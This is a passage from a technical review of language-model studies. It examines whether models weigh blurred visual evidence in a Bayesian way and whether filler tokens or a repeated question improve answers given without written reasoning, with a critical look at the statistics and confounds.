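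So the model with the highest BCS also failed to discount a source that was about twenty times less precise than the other. This is possible because the BCS measures only the sign of a change, so a model can score well by giving a blurred image slightly less weight than a sharp one, even if that weight is still far too high.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite pattern. It was most accurate with text and image together on all three tasks, and its error was lower than that of the Bayesian weighted average. The theory allows this, because the weighted average is the best *linear* combination and a model may combine its sources in other ways. A random forest, which can capture non-linear relations, predicted Maverick's combined answers from its separate answers to text and image better than any weighted average did.

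If the Bayesian average is a lower standard that a model can exceed, beating it is evidence of skill but not of Bayesian weighting. Ma and colleagues likewise treat this measure as one of capability, not proof of a strategy.

### The same average from guessing

In the earlier example, the marker is at 0.8 and the prior mean is 0.5. A Bayesian observer with a reading error of 0.1 answers 0.65 on average. A model that reads the marker correctly on half the trials and answers 0.5 on the other half because it can't make out the picture would also average 0.65.

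Testing other marker positions doesn't distinguish the two models. For a marker at 0.6, both average 0.55, and plotting either model's averages against the true position gives the same line, with a slope of 0.5. More blur would lower both slopes, the second model's because it would guess more often, so both models would get +1 on the BCS.

Only the full distribution of answers separates the Bayesian observer from the guesser. The observer's answers form a single hump around 0.65 with an SD of 0.05, while the guesser's form two spikes, at 0.8 and 0.5, with an SD of 0.15. The guesser's root-mean-square error is also larger, at 0.21 against the observer's 0.16.

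Researchers in human perception have dealt with the same problem, which they usually call switching. In *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements*, people counted flashes and beeps. The fitted spreads were 0.77 for vision and 0.49 for hearing, so the inverse-variance rule gives hearing a weight of about 71%. For one flash and three beeps, the best combined estimate is about 2.4. A person who reported the beeps 71% of the time and the flash otherwise would also average 2.4, without ever combining them. The researchers therefore compared a model of partial integration with two models of switching, separately for each person.

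*Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* took a similar precaution by adding a switching probability to each participant's model. This probability averaged about 0.20 in one dataset and 0.21 in the other, low enough to make combination the more likely strategy. *Numerosity Perception in Peripheral Vision* simulated 1,000 answers to a single display under each rule. Integration predicts that such repeated answers form a single Gaussian distribution.

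Human estimates often cluster around more than one value. In *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, 63% of the distributions of estimates before training had two peaks and another 13% had three. The main peak was usually on the correct side of a category boundary and the second on the wrong side. The average of such a distribution can fall on a value that hardly anyone reported.

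This would be fairly easy to check in a language model. To measure errors in reading the picture, a researcher could draw the same marker position in many slightly different pictures, for example by moving the whole line within the frame, and blur each one equally. Sending the same prompt many times would not measure these errors, because the network processes an identical picture in almost the same way each time, so the spread of the answers reflects sampling from the model's probabilities.

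Two spikes in the model's answers wouldn't prove that it ignores uncertainty. If half the pictures were unreadable and the other half clear, answering 0.5 for the first group and 0.8 for the second would be the best strategy. That strategy would be poor if all the pictures were equally blurred and each still contained some information.

### Other routes to the middle

If a model moves toward the prior after being told to "behave like a Bayesian observer", this shows that it can follow the instruction. It doesn't show that the model weighs uncertainty spontaneously, which is what the study was designed to detect. The warning about noise raises the same difficulty. It might make a model cautious even when the images are sharp, so researchers need to vary the warning and the blur separately. Giving the models the wrong numerical range increased their errors, so they do use the prompt's information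 about the prior, even when it is misleading.

The model may simply copy its earlier answers, which are in the prompt. If it copies a random earlier answer on a fifth of the trials, its average answer moves a fifth of the way to the session's mean, as if w_prior were 0.2. If it copies more often when the picture is hard to read, w_prior rises with blur. A model that relies on its latest answer will resemble the Kalman filter in particular.

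In preliminary runs for *CME-SpectrumBench*, a test of how well models analyse data from physics experiments, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes copied the answers to the worked examples in the prompt without analysing the new case. They made sure that the example answers never matched the right answer, so copying couldn't raise the score. In a marker task, though, copied answers fall within the session's range and can pass for good estimates. One check would be to add 0.1 to all the earlier answers in the prompt and leave the earlier pictures unchanged. The pictures would still imply the same prior, so a model that learned its prior from them should give mostly the same estimates, while a model that copies answers would give higher ones.

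A model might default to 0.5 whenever a marker is hard to read. If the markers in a session lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the prior mean is 0.25, so weighing uncertainty should lower the estimate for a blurred marker at 0.35, while defaulting to 0.5 would raise it. The overlapping sessions in the study by Ma and colleagues allow this comparison.

A prior with two peaks is a stricter test because it can distinguish a model that weighs uncertainty from one that only moves its answers toward the middle of the range it has seen. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025), people saw stimuli that clustered around two values, and their estimates moved toward each cluster from both sides. With clusters at 0.3 and 0.7, a Bayesian observer who gets a noisy reading of 0.6 should answer somewhat above 0.6, while an observer who only moves toward the middle should answer below it.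 Ma and colleagues drew their values evenly from each range, so their data can't distinguish these two behaviors.

**Frequent tokens.** A more general fallback would apply to any prompt, with or without an image. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied what models predict when the context gives them little to go on. In the last step of a forward pass, the model multiplies its final hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token. The researchers found one direction in the space of hidden states that reproduces the unigram distribution, meaning how often each token occurs in training text regardless of context. The further the final state points that way, the more the prediction favours common tokens:

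P(token | context) ∝ P(token in training text)^λ × L(token).

L is the support that the context gives to a token, and λ is the strength of the fallback. Suppose one token is ten times as common as another, but L is three times as large for the rarer one. At λ = 1, the common token is more likely by 10 to 3. At λ = 0.3, its advantage from being common shrinks from a factor of 10 to about 2, so the rarer token is more likely by about 3 to 2.

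Liu and colleagues measured λ over 200 passages from Wikipedia. λ started high and fell as each passage went on, but in a small Llama model it stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. When they joined the start of one article to the middle of another, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. So λ varies with how informative the context is, not just with its length.

When the evidence is poor, a model may fall back on a prior over tokens in general, learned in training, rather than a prior over marker positions in the current session. This behavior looks a lot like that of a Bayesian observer returning to the prior, but a blurred image could push the model toward common digits without the model forming any estimate of how uncertain the position is.

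There is some causal evidence that the fallback matters. The researchers reduced λ by 35% in a three-billion-parameter Llama model as it solved 1,536 school mathematics problems in writing. Its errors fell by 14.3%, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Changes of the same size in a random direction only lowered accuracy. The 14.3% is the best result from a range of settings, so it probably overstates the gain. In a repeat on nine models, the best setting improved every model, but only two of the improvements were significant.

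This account of the blur results remains speculative. Liu and colleagues worked with text and suggest only tentatively that models may have separate fallbacks for categories such as numerals. The effect also tends to shrink as models get larger. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, λ fell below zero once there was enough context, which means the model was suppressing common tokens. Moving the session's range would test this account too, since the frequency of digits in training text doesn't change between sessions.

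### Sensitivity and criterion

Yes-or-no questions make it easier to separate a loss of information from a change in willingness to give one of the answers. Suppose the question is whether the marker lies to the right of the midpoint. The hit rate H is the share of right-hand markers that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of left-hand markers that do. Signal detection theory turns these into two numbers:

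d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a Gaussian curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the answers distinguish the two kinds of marker. The criterion, c, measures reluctance to answer "yes".

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Sharp image, reluctant to answer "yes" | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
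| Blurred image | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Blur and a new reluctance to say "yes" each lower the hit rate from 84% to 69%. A researcher who tested only right-hand markers couldn't tell which had caused the drop, and might mistake the reluctance for a loss of perception.

An ideal observer adds the evidence to the base rate, the share of cases in which "yes" is right:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

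If 80% of the markers are on the right, the prior odds are 4 to 1 for "yes". Clear evidence of 20 to 1 for the left outweighs this, leaving odds of 5 to 1 for "no". If blur weakens the evidence to 2 to 1, the odds become 2 to 1 for "yes". So the base rate should decide more answers when the image is poor, but it should move the log odds by the same amount whether the image is clear or poor.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the base-rate half of this. He asked six open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, testing each model both before and after post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. He measured sensitivity and criterion from the probabilities of the two answers, so he could detect shifts that didn't change the answer.

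Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, though the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. The stated share therefore mostly affected how readily the models answered "AI", not how well they told the texts apart.

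The models usually shifted by the wrong amount. Raising the prior from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal observer's log odds should rise by 2.77 (the natural log of 16) for every text. The base models' log odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, up to about four times the ideal amount. The sixth, a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason, stayed at about 1.2.

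The shift also depended on wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it dropped from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first, although the information was the same. Laubrock also points out that post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general, so part of the overshoot may reflect that tendency rather than a special weight on base rates.

All of these models shifted in the right direction, but one shifted by as little as 6% of the amount the base rate implied and another by almost 400%. It is hard to describe both as weighing the evidence correctly, though both would score perfectly if only the direction of the shift counted. Laubrock varied the base rate but not the quality of the texts. A full test would also degrade the evidence, and check that the effect of the base rate on the log odds stays constant while the effect of the evidence shrinks.

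### A spectrum that noise seemed to correct

In all the cases so far, worse evidence should make answers less accurate, and the question was whether the model limits that loss sensibly. *CME-SpectrumBench* includes a case where a little noise seemed to improve an answer.

The benchmark contains 190 questions about simulated spectra from physics experiments. Each spectrum is a table of about 10,000 numbers, which a physicist would view as an image with bright and dark regions. In one type of question, the model has to trace a curved bright band that links the energy of electrons to their momentum. The prompt includes solved examples. The amount of noise varies between versions and is measured as the average noise intensity relative to the spectrum's brightest point.

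Wong and colleagues show how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview answered this question at three noise levels. Its answer hardly followed the curve with no noise, followed it approximately at 10% noise, and resembled a random walk at 40%. They write that the small amount of noise seemed to "kick" the model out of an incorrect answer, and they postulate that it may turn models away from bad shortcuts.

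That is possible, and the copying in Wong and colleagues' preliminary runs shows that the models do take shortcuts. But the case concerns one model and one type of question, and the researchers chose it because the result was surprising. The leaderboard alone covers 20 models and 38 types of question, which gives 760 opportunities for a score to rise between the lowest noise level and the next, so regression to the mean would produce some striking recoveries. The researchers give no error bars for the leaderboard because enough repeated runs would have cost too much.

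Repeated runs would first have to show that the model consistently fails on the clean spectrum. If it fails on 19 of 20 clean runs and succeeds on 12 of 20 at 10% noise, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The runs at 10% should use many different random patterns of noise, since one pattern might happen to brighten the right part of the table. They should also cover many curves of the same type, chosen before anyone has seen the answers.

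The improvement from noise would also have to exceed the improvement from a harmless edit. Noise changes thousands of numbers in the prompt, but so does multiplying every intensity by 0.9, which barely changes the shape of the spectrum. If rescaling corrects the answer as often as noise does, the model just happened to do badly on the exact numbers in the clean prompt. To support the idea about shortcuts, the wrong answers on clean spectra should match an identifiable shortcut, such as repeating an example's answer, and those matches should become rarer as noise is added.

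On average, Wong and colleagues found the ordinary pattern of lower scores on degraded spectra. When it had to answer without running code, the best model scored 0.48 out of 1 on the spectra with the least noise or blur and 0.34 over all of them. The scoring can also hide or exaggerate what a plot seems to show. An answer off by the typical experimental error gets 0.5, one off by five times as much gets about 0.04, and one off by ten times as much gets 0.01, so a curve can look much better while its score barely rises.

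If the rescue were real, it would count against the view that the model weighs its evidence well. An ideal observer can't gain on average from noisier data, because it could always add the noise itself if that helped, so a reliable gain would mean that the model had been misusing the clean spectrum. The gain would also be weak evidence about implicit reasoning, because Wong and colleagues tested models that reason in writing before they answer, and the noise may have changed what they wrote.

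## Do meaningless tokens reliably improve answers given without written reasoning?

Filler tokens don't change the evidence. Unlike with blurred images, then, no formula predicts how far they should shift an answer, and researchers can only measure whether accuracy rises. Filler raises accuracy by between a few and thirty percentage points in some recent models, but other models gain nothing on the same questions.

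### How the view changed

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of commercial models with rows of periods. According to Brauer and colleagues, the periods gave no benefit, which suggested that ordinary models can't use filler. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a blog post inspired by those experiments, tested text such as "a b c d e" before the answer to a maths problem and reported no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

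A fixed, meaningless string can't provide information about any particular task, but it can still give the model more positions at which to compute. Filler could therefore help, although one commenter on the post argued that its lack of information should make it always neutral or harmful. Whether the model uses the extra positions presumably depends on its training, and ordinary text does little to teach it to compute over a row of dots.

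Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) can learn to benefit from meaningless tokens. The models had to train on written reasoning for the same narrow task, and that reasoning had to break into independent pieces. For example, a search for two numbers in a list that add up to 100 can be split this way because each pair can be checked separately. Pfau and colleagues also cautioned that the lack of a measured benefit in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 leaves open whether the architecture prevents models from using filler or whether larger models would start to benefit from it.

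Goyal and colleagues, also in 2024, trained models with a special pause token. The models improved on several benchmarks when the token was included throughout pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Results were mixed when it was added only in a later, shorter phase.

By late 2025, the usual view was that filler helps only models trained to use it. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* challenged this view by reporting gains in commercial models that, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, had no such training. Brauer and colleagues write that Greenblatt overturned the earlier view for the largest models. Baherwani and colleagues write that his results suggest an emergent ability, one that appears as models improve without anyone aiming for it.

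Greenblatt dates the effect back to Claude 3 Opus, but he had no filler data for that model. He based the date on a test that repeated the question, which raised the model's score on competition problems from 19.2% to 21.9% (p = 0.016). In his tests, the models that clearly gained from filler itself are all from 2025.

### Which models gain

On generated arithmetic, Greenblatt compared 17 models with and without counting to 100. Five improved significantly, Gemini 3 Pro got much worse, and the other 11 showed no significant change. On competition problems, with counting to 300, eight improved and nine didn't change significantly. Three of the eight gains had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so they would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 17 tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, showed no significant gain on either test.

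Baherwani and colleagues then tested 13 models on two sets of 1,000 problems. One set had nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as adding, multiplying or finding a remainder. The other had multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was again the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The table shows accuracy without and with filler for the ten models whose replies the researchers could prefill.

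| Model | Arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0% → 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8% → 81.8% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6% → 77.9% | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0% → 65.8% | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | −0.6 | 92.0% → 95.1% | +3.1 |
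| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | −2.9 | 99.3% → 99.2% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | +0.6 | 77.0% → 82.7% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | +0.2 | 31.5% → 35.8% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | +1.5 | 42.2% → 39.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6% → 69.2% | −0.4 |

The paper describes its error margins as 95% confidence intervals, but they appear to be only half that wide. For Opus 4.5 on arithmetic the margin is ±1.6 points, and √(0.458 × 0.542 / 1,000) is 1.6%, which is one standard error. The gain of 11.2 points is still about five standard errors of the difference, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The 4.3 points that GLM-4.7 gained on multiplication are only about two, and the loss for GLM-5 is well within the noise. (These are rough figures that ignore the pairing of the problems, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise.)

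The three models missing from the table are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 has the largest arithmetic gain in the paper, from 61.7% to 91.7%. But judging by its error margin, the second figure comes from only about 80 of the 1,000 problems, because the researchers discarded replies with written reasoning.

Baherwani and colleagues followed Greenblatt's method for the arithmetic problems, so we can check whether the results repeat for models in both studies. Opus 4.5 gained 11.9 points in Greenblatt's study and 11.2 in theirs. Sonnet 4.5 gained 5.7 and 8.7. Qwen3-235B lost 1.2 and 1.3, but neither loss was significant. This is good evidence that some models consistently gain and others don't, at least on this task. Baherwani and colleagues also copied much of Greenblatt's prompt, including the ten examples, so their study can't show that the gain would hold with a different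 layout.

### One model, many tasks

The DeepSeek V3 family appears in all three of these studies, so it shows how much depends on the task.

| Task | Without filler | With filler | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | +29.9 | Brauer and colleagues |
| One fact plus a given number | 54% | 72% | +18 | Brauer and colleagues |
| A letter in the name of a capital or an element | 61% | 70% | +9 | Brauer and colleagues |
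| Four-digit multiplication (V3.2) | 70.6% | 77.9% | +7.3 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% | +3.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Competition problems | 28.2% | 30.4% | +2.2 | Greenblatt |
| Generated arithmetic | 16.7% | 18.0% | +1.3 | Greenblatt |
| Generated arithmetic (V3.2) | 34.5% | 32.7% | −1.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |

In the systems of equations, a prompt gives values to some variables with nonsense names and defines others in terms of them. In one example, bec is 50 and cad is 2 × bec − 21, or 79. The model has to find 2 × cad − 29, which is 129. The prompt also defines variables that the answer doesn't depend on, so the model has to pick out the ones it needs.

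A gain of thirty points over 800 questions can't be chance. Brauer and colleagues found a significant gain at every length of filler they tried, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky length. But some of the smaller figures are the best of several filler types and lengths, so they probably overstate the typical effect a little.

The largest gain comes from a chain of steps in which each depends on the last, which is odd because dots should help only with parallel work. Greenblatt makes a similar point about his own problems, which he considers especially serial. Four short steps may already fit within DeepSeek's 60 layers, and the extra positions may help match names to values, but accuracy alone can't confirm this.

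Brauer and colleagues also chose questions on which meaningless tokens were more likely to help. For the task that adds a number to one fact, they kept only facts that the model recalled in at least three of four attempts. Most of the remaining errors should therefore come from combining the fact with the number, which extra computation might fix. A model can fail a competition problem for many other reasons, such as missing an idea or misreading a diagram, and dots are unlikely to fix either.

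Other open models gained on the same tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 went from 27.3% to 35.6% on sums of two atomic numbers and from 69% to 75% on letters. On systems of equations it went from 18.4% to 36.4%, but the researchers gave it an easier version to raise its starting score. Moonshot trained its successor, Kimi K2.5, to reason in writing. With that reasoning switched off, Kimi K2.5 improved from 39% to 48% on atomic numbers and from 31% to 46% on equations. The largest Qwen 3 model in the study gained four points on letters and nothing on addition.

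In Redwood Research's tests, filler seems to have greatly improved the most capable closed models' performance on questions that chain several facts. With counting to 300 as the filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

Baherwani and colleagues also embedded an instruction in another task, telling Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products that got an "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, without making the other answers less accurate. A product is odd exactly when both factors are, so the last digit of each number in the question is enough to tell, although Baherwani and colleagues describe this as computing a property of an answer that the model has not yet produced. Opus 4.5 showed no significant gain on two harder conditions, which involved remainders after division by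 3 and by 7.

Qwen3-235B responded very differently to the same instruction. It never answered "N/A" without filler, but it answered "N/A" for 98.8% of the odd products when it wrote out its own counting filler. This jump looks more like a change in whether the model follows the instruction than an improvement in arithmetic, and its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%.

### Floors and ceilings

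GPT-5.5 got 98.5% on multiplication without filler, so it could gain at most 1.5 points, and it gained all of them. A model that can't do a task at all has no ability for extra computation to improve. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines without solved examples, it got 0% on multiplication, both without filler and with each of 17 kinds of filler.

To compare gains between these extremes, we can look at the odds of a right answer. Filler raised the odds for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic from 0.458/0.542 to 0.570/0.430, which multiplies them by about 1.57. If filler did the same for a model with a different starting score p, its new score would be

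1.57·p / (1 − p + 1.57·p).

Gemini 3 Flash starts at 96.0% on multiplication, so this gives 97.4%, a gain of 1.4 points. The observed gain was 1.0 point. Baherwani and colleagues rightly call that gain insignificant, but it doesn't show that filler works less well for Gemini on multiplication than for Opus on arithmetic, because Gemini's accuracy starts too close to 100% to tell a useful effect from none.

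A low starting score is a less convincing explanation for the null result here. Qwen3-235B starts at 11.0% on arithmetic, and the formula gives 16.2%, but the model scored 9.7%, nearly five standard errors below that. A low starting score would explain the null result only if most of the problems were so far out of reach that even a large improvement in the odds left the model with almost no chance of solving them. That may well be true of problems with seven nested operations, but we can't determine this from the overall score.

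Starting scores also fail to explain why models that begin at the same level diverge:

- On multiplication, DeepSeek V3.2 starts at 70.6% and gains 7.3 points, while Qwen3-235B starts at 69.6% and loses 0.4.
- On arithmetic, Sonnet 4.5 starts at 31.5% and gains 8.7 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 starts at 34.5% and loses 1.8.

DeepSeek V3.2 benefits from filler in one comparison but not in the other, so we can't sort models by whether they can use filler. The effect depends on the combination of model and task, and nobody has yet found a rule that predicts it.

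Baseline scores are not very stable either. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% on multiplication and 18.9% on arithmetic through a commercial service, but 90.6% and 0.9% on the researchers' own machines. Qwen3-235B's score on multiplication without examples or filler is 57.3% in one of the paper's tables and between 40% and 42% in another. These gaps are larger than most of the gains from filler, so a filler score can safely be compared only with a baseline score from the same run.

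### Small models and multiple-choice questions

In Greenblatt's tests, Anthropic's small Haiku models did not improve significantly with filler, while the large Opus models improved a lot. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) report the opposite pattern in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*. They tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without solved examples, on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with about 14,000 questions, and on the harder part of ARC, a set of 1,172 school science questions. The filler was repeated spaces, periods, dashes or similar characters just before "Answer:", and the model's answer was the option letter with the highest probability.

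The largest gain was 12.4 points, in SmolLM2, the smallest model. Most questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | MMLU, no filler | MMLU, 64 spaces | ARC, no filler | ARC, 64 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.0% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 78.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
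| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.7% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

SmolLM2's accuracy of 42.7% was not far above chance. A model would get that score if it reliably answered about 24% of the questions and picked at random among four options on the rest. Such a model could improve without any extra reasoning. For example, a bias toward the letter A may outweigh a weak preference for the right option, and anything that reduces the bias will raise the score. The gain on ARC is too big for chance, but it is poor evidence of added computation.

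Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more because they have less capacity. The table only weakly supports this. Gemma, the second smallest, did worse on MMLU with added spaces at every length tested, while Llama, which is twice its size, improved. The two Qwen models had little room to improve on ARC, but their MMLU scores also barely changed, even though they could have risen by 17 to 21 points. Without SmolLM2, there would be no clear trend with size.

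They also tested two sets of maths problems, and the smallest model again improved the most. The prompts in those tests included written reasoning from the dataset, so the results aren't evidence about answers given without it.

### When the ability appears in training

Jang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They gave each version the ARC questions with 64 line breaks as filler. The filler lowered accuracy through most of pretraining, and scores with filler matched and then slightly exceeded those without it only near the end. At every step of post-training, scores with filler were about one point higher.

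One point is about 12 questions. The 14 versions from post-training all agree, but they are close copies of one another and answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be. The early harm is easier to believe than the late benefit. A model probably has to train on a lot of text before it stops predicting that something else will follow a long run of line breaks.

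Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler. They first had it imitate filler written by Opus 4.5, and it learned to reproduce the sequences but did not benefit from them. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, on multiplication problems. The model's accuracy without examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But in a later test on 10,000 problems, it got 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference easily explained by chance.

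Small transformers can learn to use filler tokens on a narrow task, and some large commercial models use them without known training, so it is unclear why deliberately training a large open model to use them failed. The companies don't publish their training data, which may include something that indirectly teaches models to use filler.

### The number of solved examples

The studies differ in how many solved examples they put in the prompt. Jang and colleagues used none, Brauer and colleagues five, and the other two ten. The number does matter. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, each 100 tokens long, with Qwen3-235B on multiplication:

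| Examples in the prompt | Average change | Spread between fillers (SD) | Fillers that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 12 of 17 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 16 of 17 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 12 of 17 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 9 of 17 |

The choice of filler makes a large difference when the prompt contains no examples, and a much smaller one when it does. Several kinds make answers substantially worse without examples, but the fillers that did worst were among the best with five or ten examples. A researcher who tested only one kind could therefore report a gain or a loss depending on the prompt.

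All 17 fillers in each row share one baseline, so the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. At another length with ten examples, all 17 helped, by 2.1 points on average, but this is much weaker evidence than 17 independent successes.

Still, the number of examples can't explain most of the disagreement between studies. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 five examples on every task, and its gains ranged from 3 to 30 points. Baherwani and colleagues gave all their models ten examples and found both large gains and null results.

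### How much filler

Too little or too much filler can also hide an effect. In Greenblatt's arithmetic tests, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without filler, 56.5% with counting to 30, 58.7% with counting to 100, and 55.5% with counting to 1,000. Sonnet 4.5 gained 5.7 points at 100 but only 2.4 at 1,000. GPT-4.1's score changed little with shorter filler but fell from 15.8% to 11.0% at 1,000, so a study that used only the longest filler would have found harm.

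On competition problems, accuracy changes less as the count gets longer. Opus 4.5 rose from a baseline of 45.2% to 51.5% when counting to 1,000, and was still at 50.2% when counting to 3,000.

Small open models lose much of their accuracy with fewer added tokens. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.5% of the MMLU questions correctly with 512 spaces, 64.4% with 1,024 and 32.5% with 2,048. Qwen2.5 32B got 17.2% with 8,192 spaces, well below the score from guessing.

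### Repeating the question

A second way to add tokens is to repeat the question. The copies contain no new information, but they aren't meaningless. A model can attend only to earlier tokens, so it processes the first words of a question without access to the last ones. A second copy, unlike a string of dots, lets it process every word with access to the whole question.

Greenblatt found that repetition worked at least as well as filler for most models that gained from either, and more reliably. These are his arithmetic scores for six of the 17 models:

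| Model | Question once | Counting to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score collapsed only with counting on this task. Repetition raised its score on the task by 15 points, and counting raised its score on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. GPT-5.2 gained clearly from repetition but little from filler. The same was true of Qwen3-235B on competition problems, where five copies added 4.2 points (p = 0.00007) and counting to 300 added 1.1 (p = 0.29).

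Most of the benefit comes from the first extra copy of the problem. On the full set of 3,000 arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten, then stayed level up to forty. Rereading the problem once may account for much of the gain, and having more space to compute may account for the rest.

Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repetition fairly abruptly once they are capable enough, and then all gain about the same amount, while the benefit from filler grows more gradually and levels off at a similar size. To compare models with different starting scores, he converts accuracy into the length of problem a model can solve half the time, measured by how long a strong high-school competitor would need. Repetition increases this length by a factor of about 1.3. The estimate is rough because it depends on solving times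 that Opus 4.5 itself supplied.

### What an average hides

Across Greenblatt's 17 models, filler (counting to 100) raised arithmetic accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and stating the question ten times raised it by 4.6. On competition problems, the average gains were 2.4 points for filler and 2.9 for repetition. From the 1.4-point gain alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that filler has almost no effect.

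But that average describes few of the models. Four Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained between 6 and 14 points, Gemini 3 Pro lost 21, and the other eleven changed by at most 1.5. The average depends mostly on which models Greenblatt included, and leaving out Gemini 3 Pro alone would double it to 2.9.

The null results also differ in how much they rule out. For GPT-4.1, the reported change of −1.5 points and its p-value of 0.12 imply a 95% interval from about −3.4 to +0.4, which excludes any gain large enough to matter on this task. For DeepSeek V3, the interval runs from about −1.4 to +4.0, so the test could easily miss a gain as large as the one Brauer and colleagues found for its sums of atomic numbers.

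## Could the wording, layout or scoring of the prompt produce the improvement?

Chance can't explain gains of ten points in a model like Claude Opus 4.5. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but it also changes the prompt in other ways. It may come with an explanation of its purpose, it separates the question from the answer, and it can change the form of the reply or affect which replies get scored. Baherwani and colleagues varied several of these features one at a time. Their results rule out some, but not all, of the rival explanations for Opus 4.5's gains.

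### Telling the model about the filler

The model may do better because the prompt tells it to use the filler. To test this, the researchers removed that hint from the system prompt. In this test, the filler was the word "pause", repeated, and the prompts contained ten solved examples.

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | Change | Arithmetic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | | 45.8% | |
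| Filler after the question, with hint | 80.7% | +8.9 | 52.5% | +6.7 |
| Filler after the question, no hint | 80.8% | +9.0 | 51.7% | +5.9 |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | +1.6 | 44.2% | −1.6 |
| Filler written by the model itself | 82.0% | +10.2 | 53.5% | +7.7 |

The hint made almost no difference. With 1,000 problems per condition, its effect is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way on multiplication and 4.4 on arithmetic, so it could still add a few points, but it can't account for the whole gain on either task. The researchers compared 13 models using a system prompt that doesn't mention filler and only requires an immediate numerical answer.

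Other cues remain after the hint is removed. The word "pause" has a fitting meaning, but that meaning probably matters little, because "pause" does not improve scores more than a plain count to 100, which raised Opus 4.5's scores by 10.0 and 11.2 points. The numbers came with a cue too. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt introduced them with the label "Filler:", which roughly indicates what they are even without an explanation.

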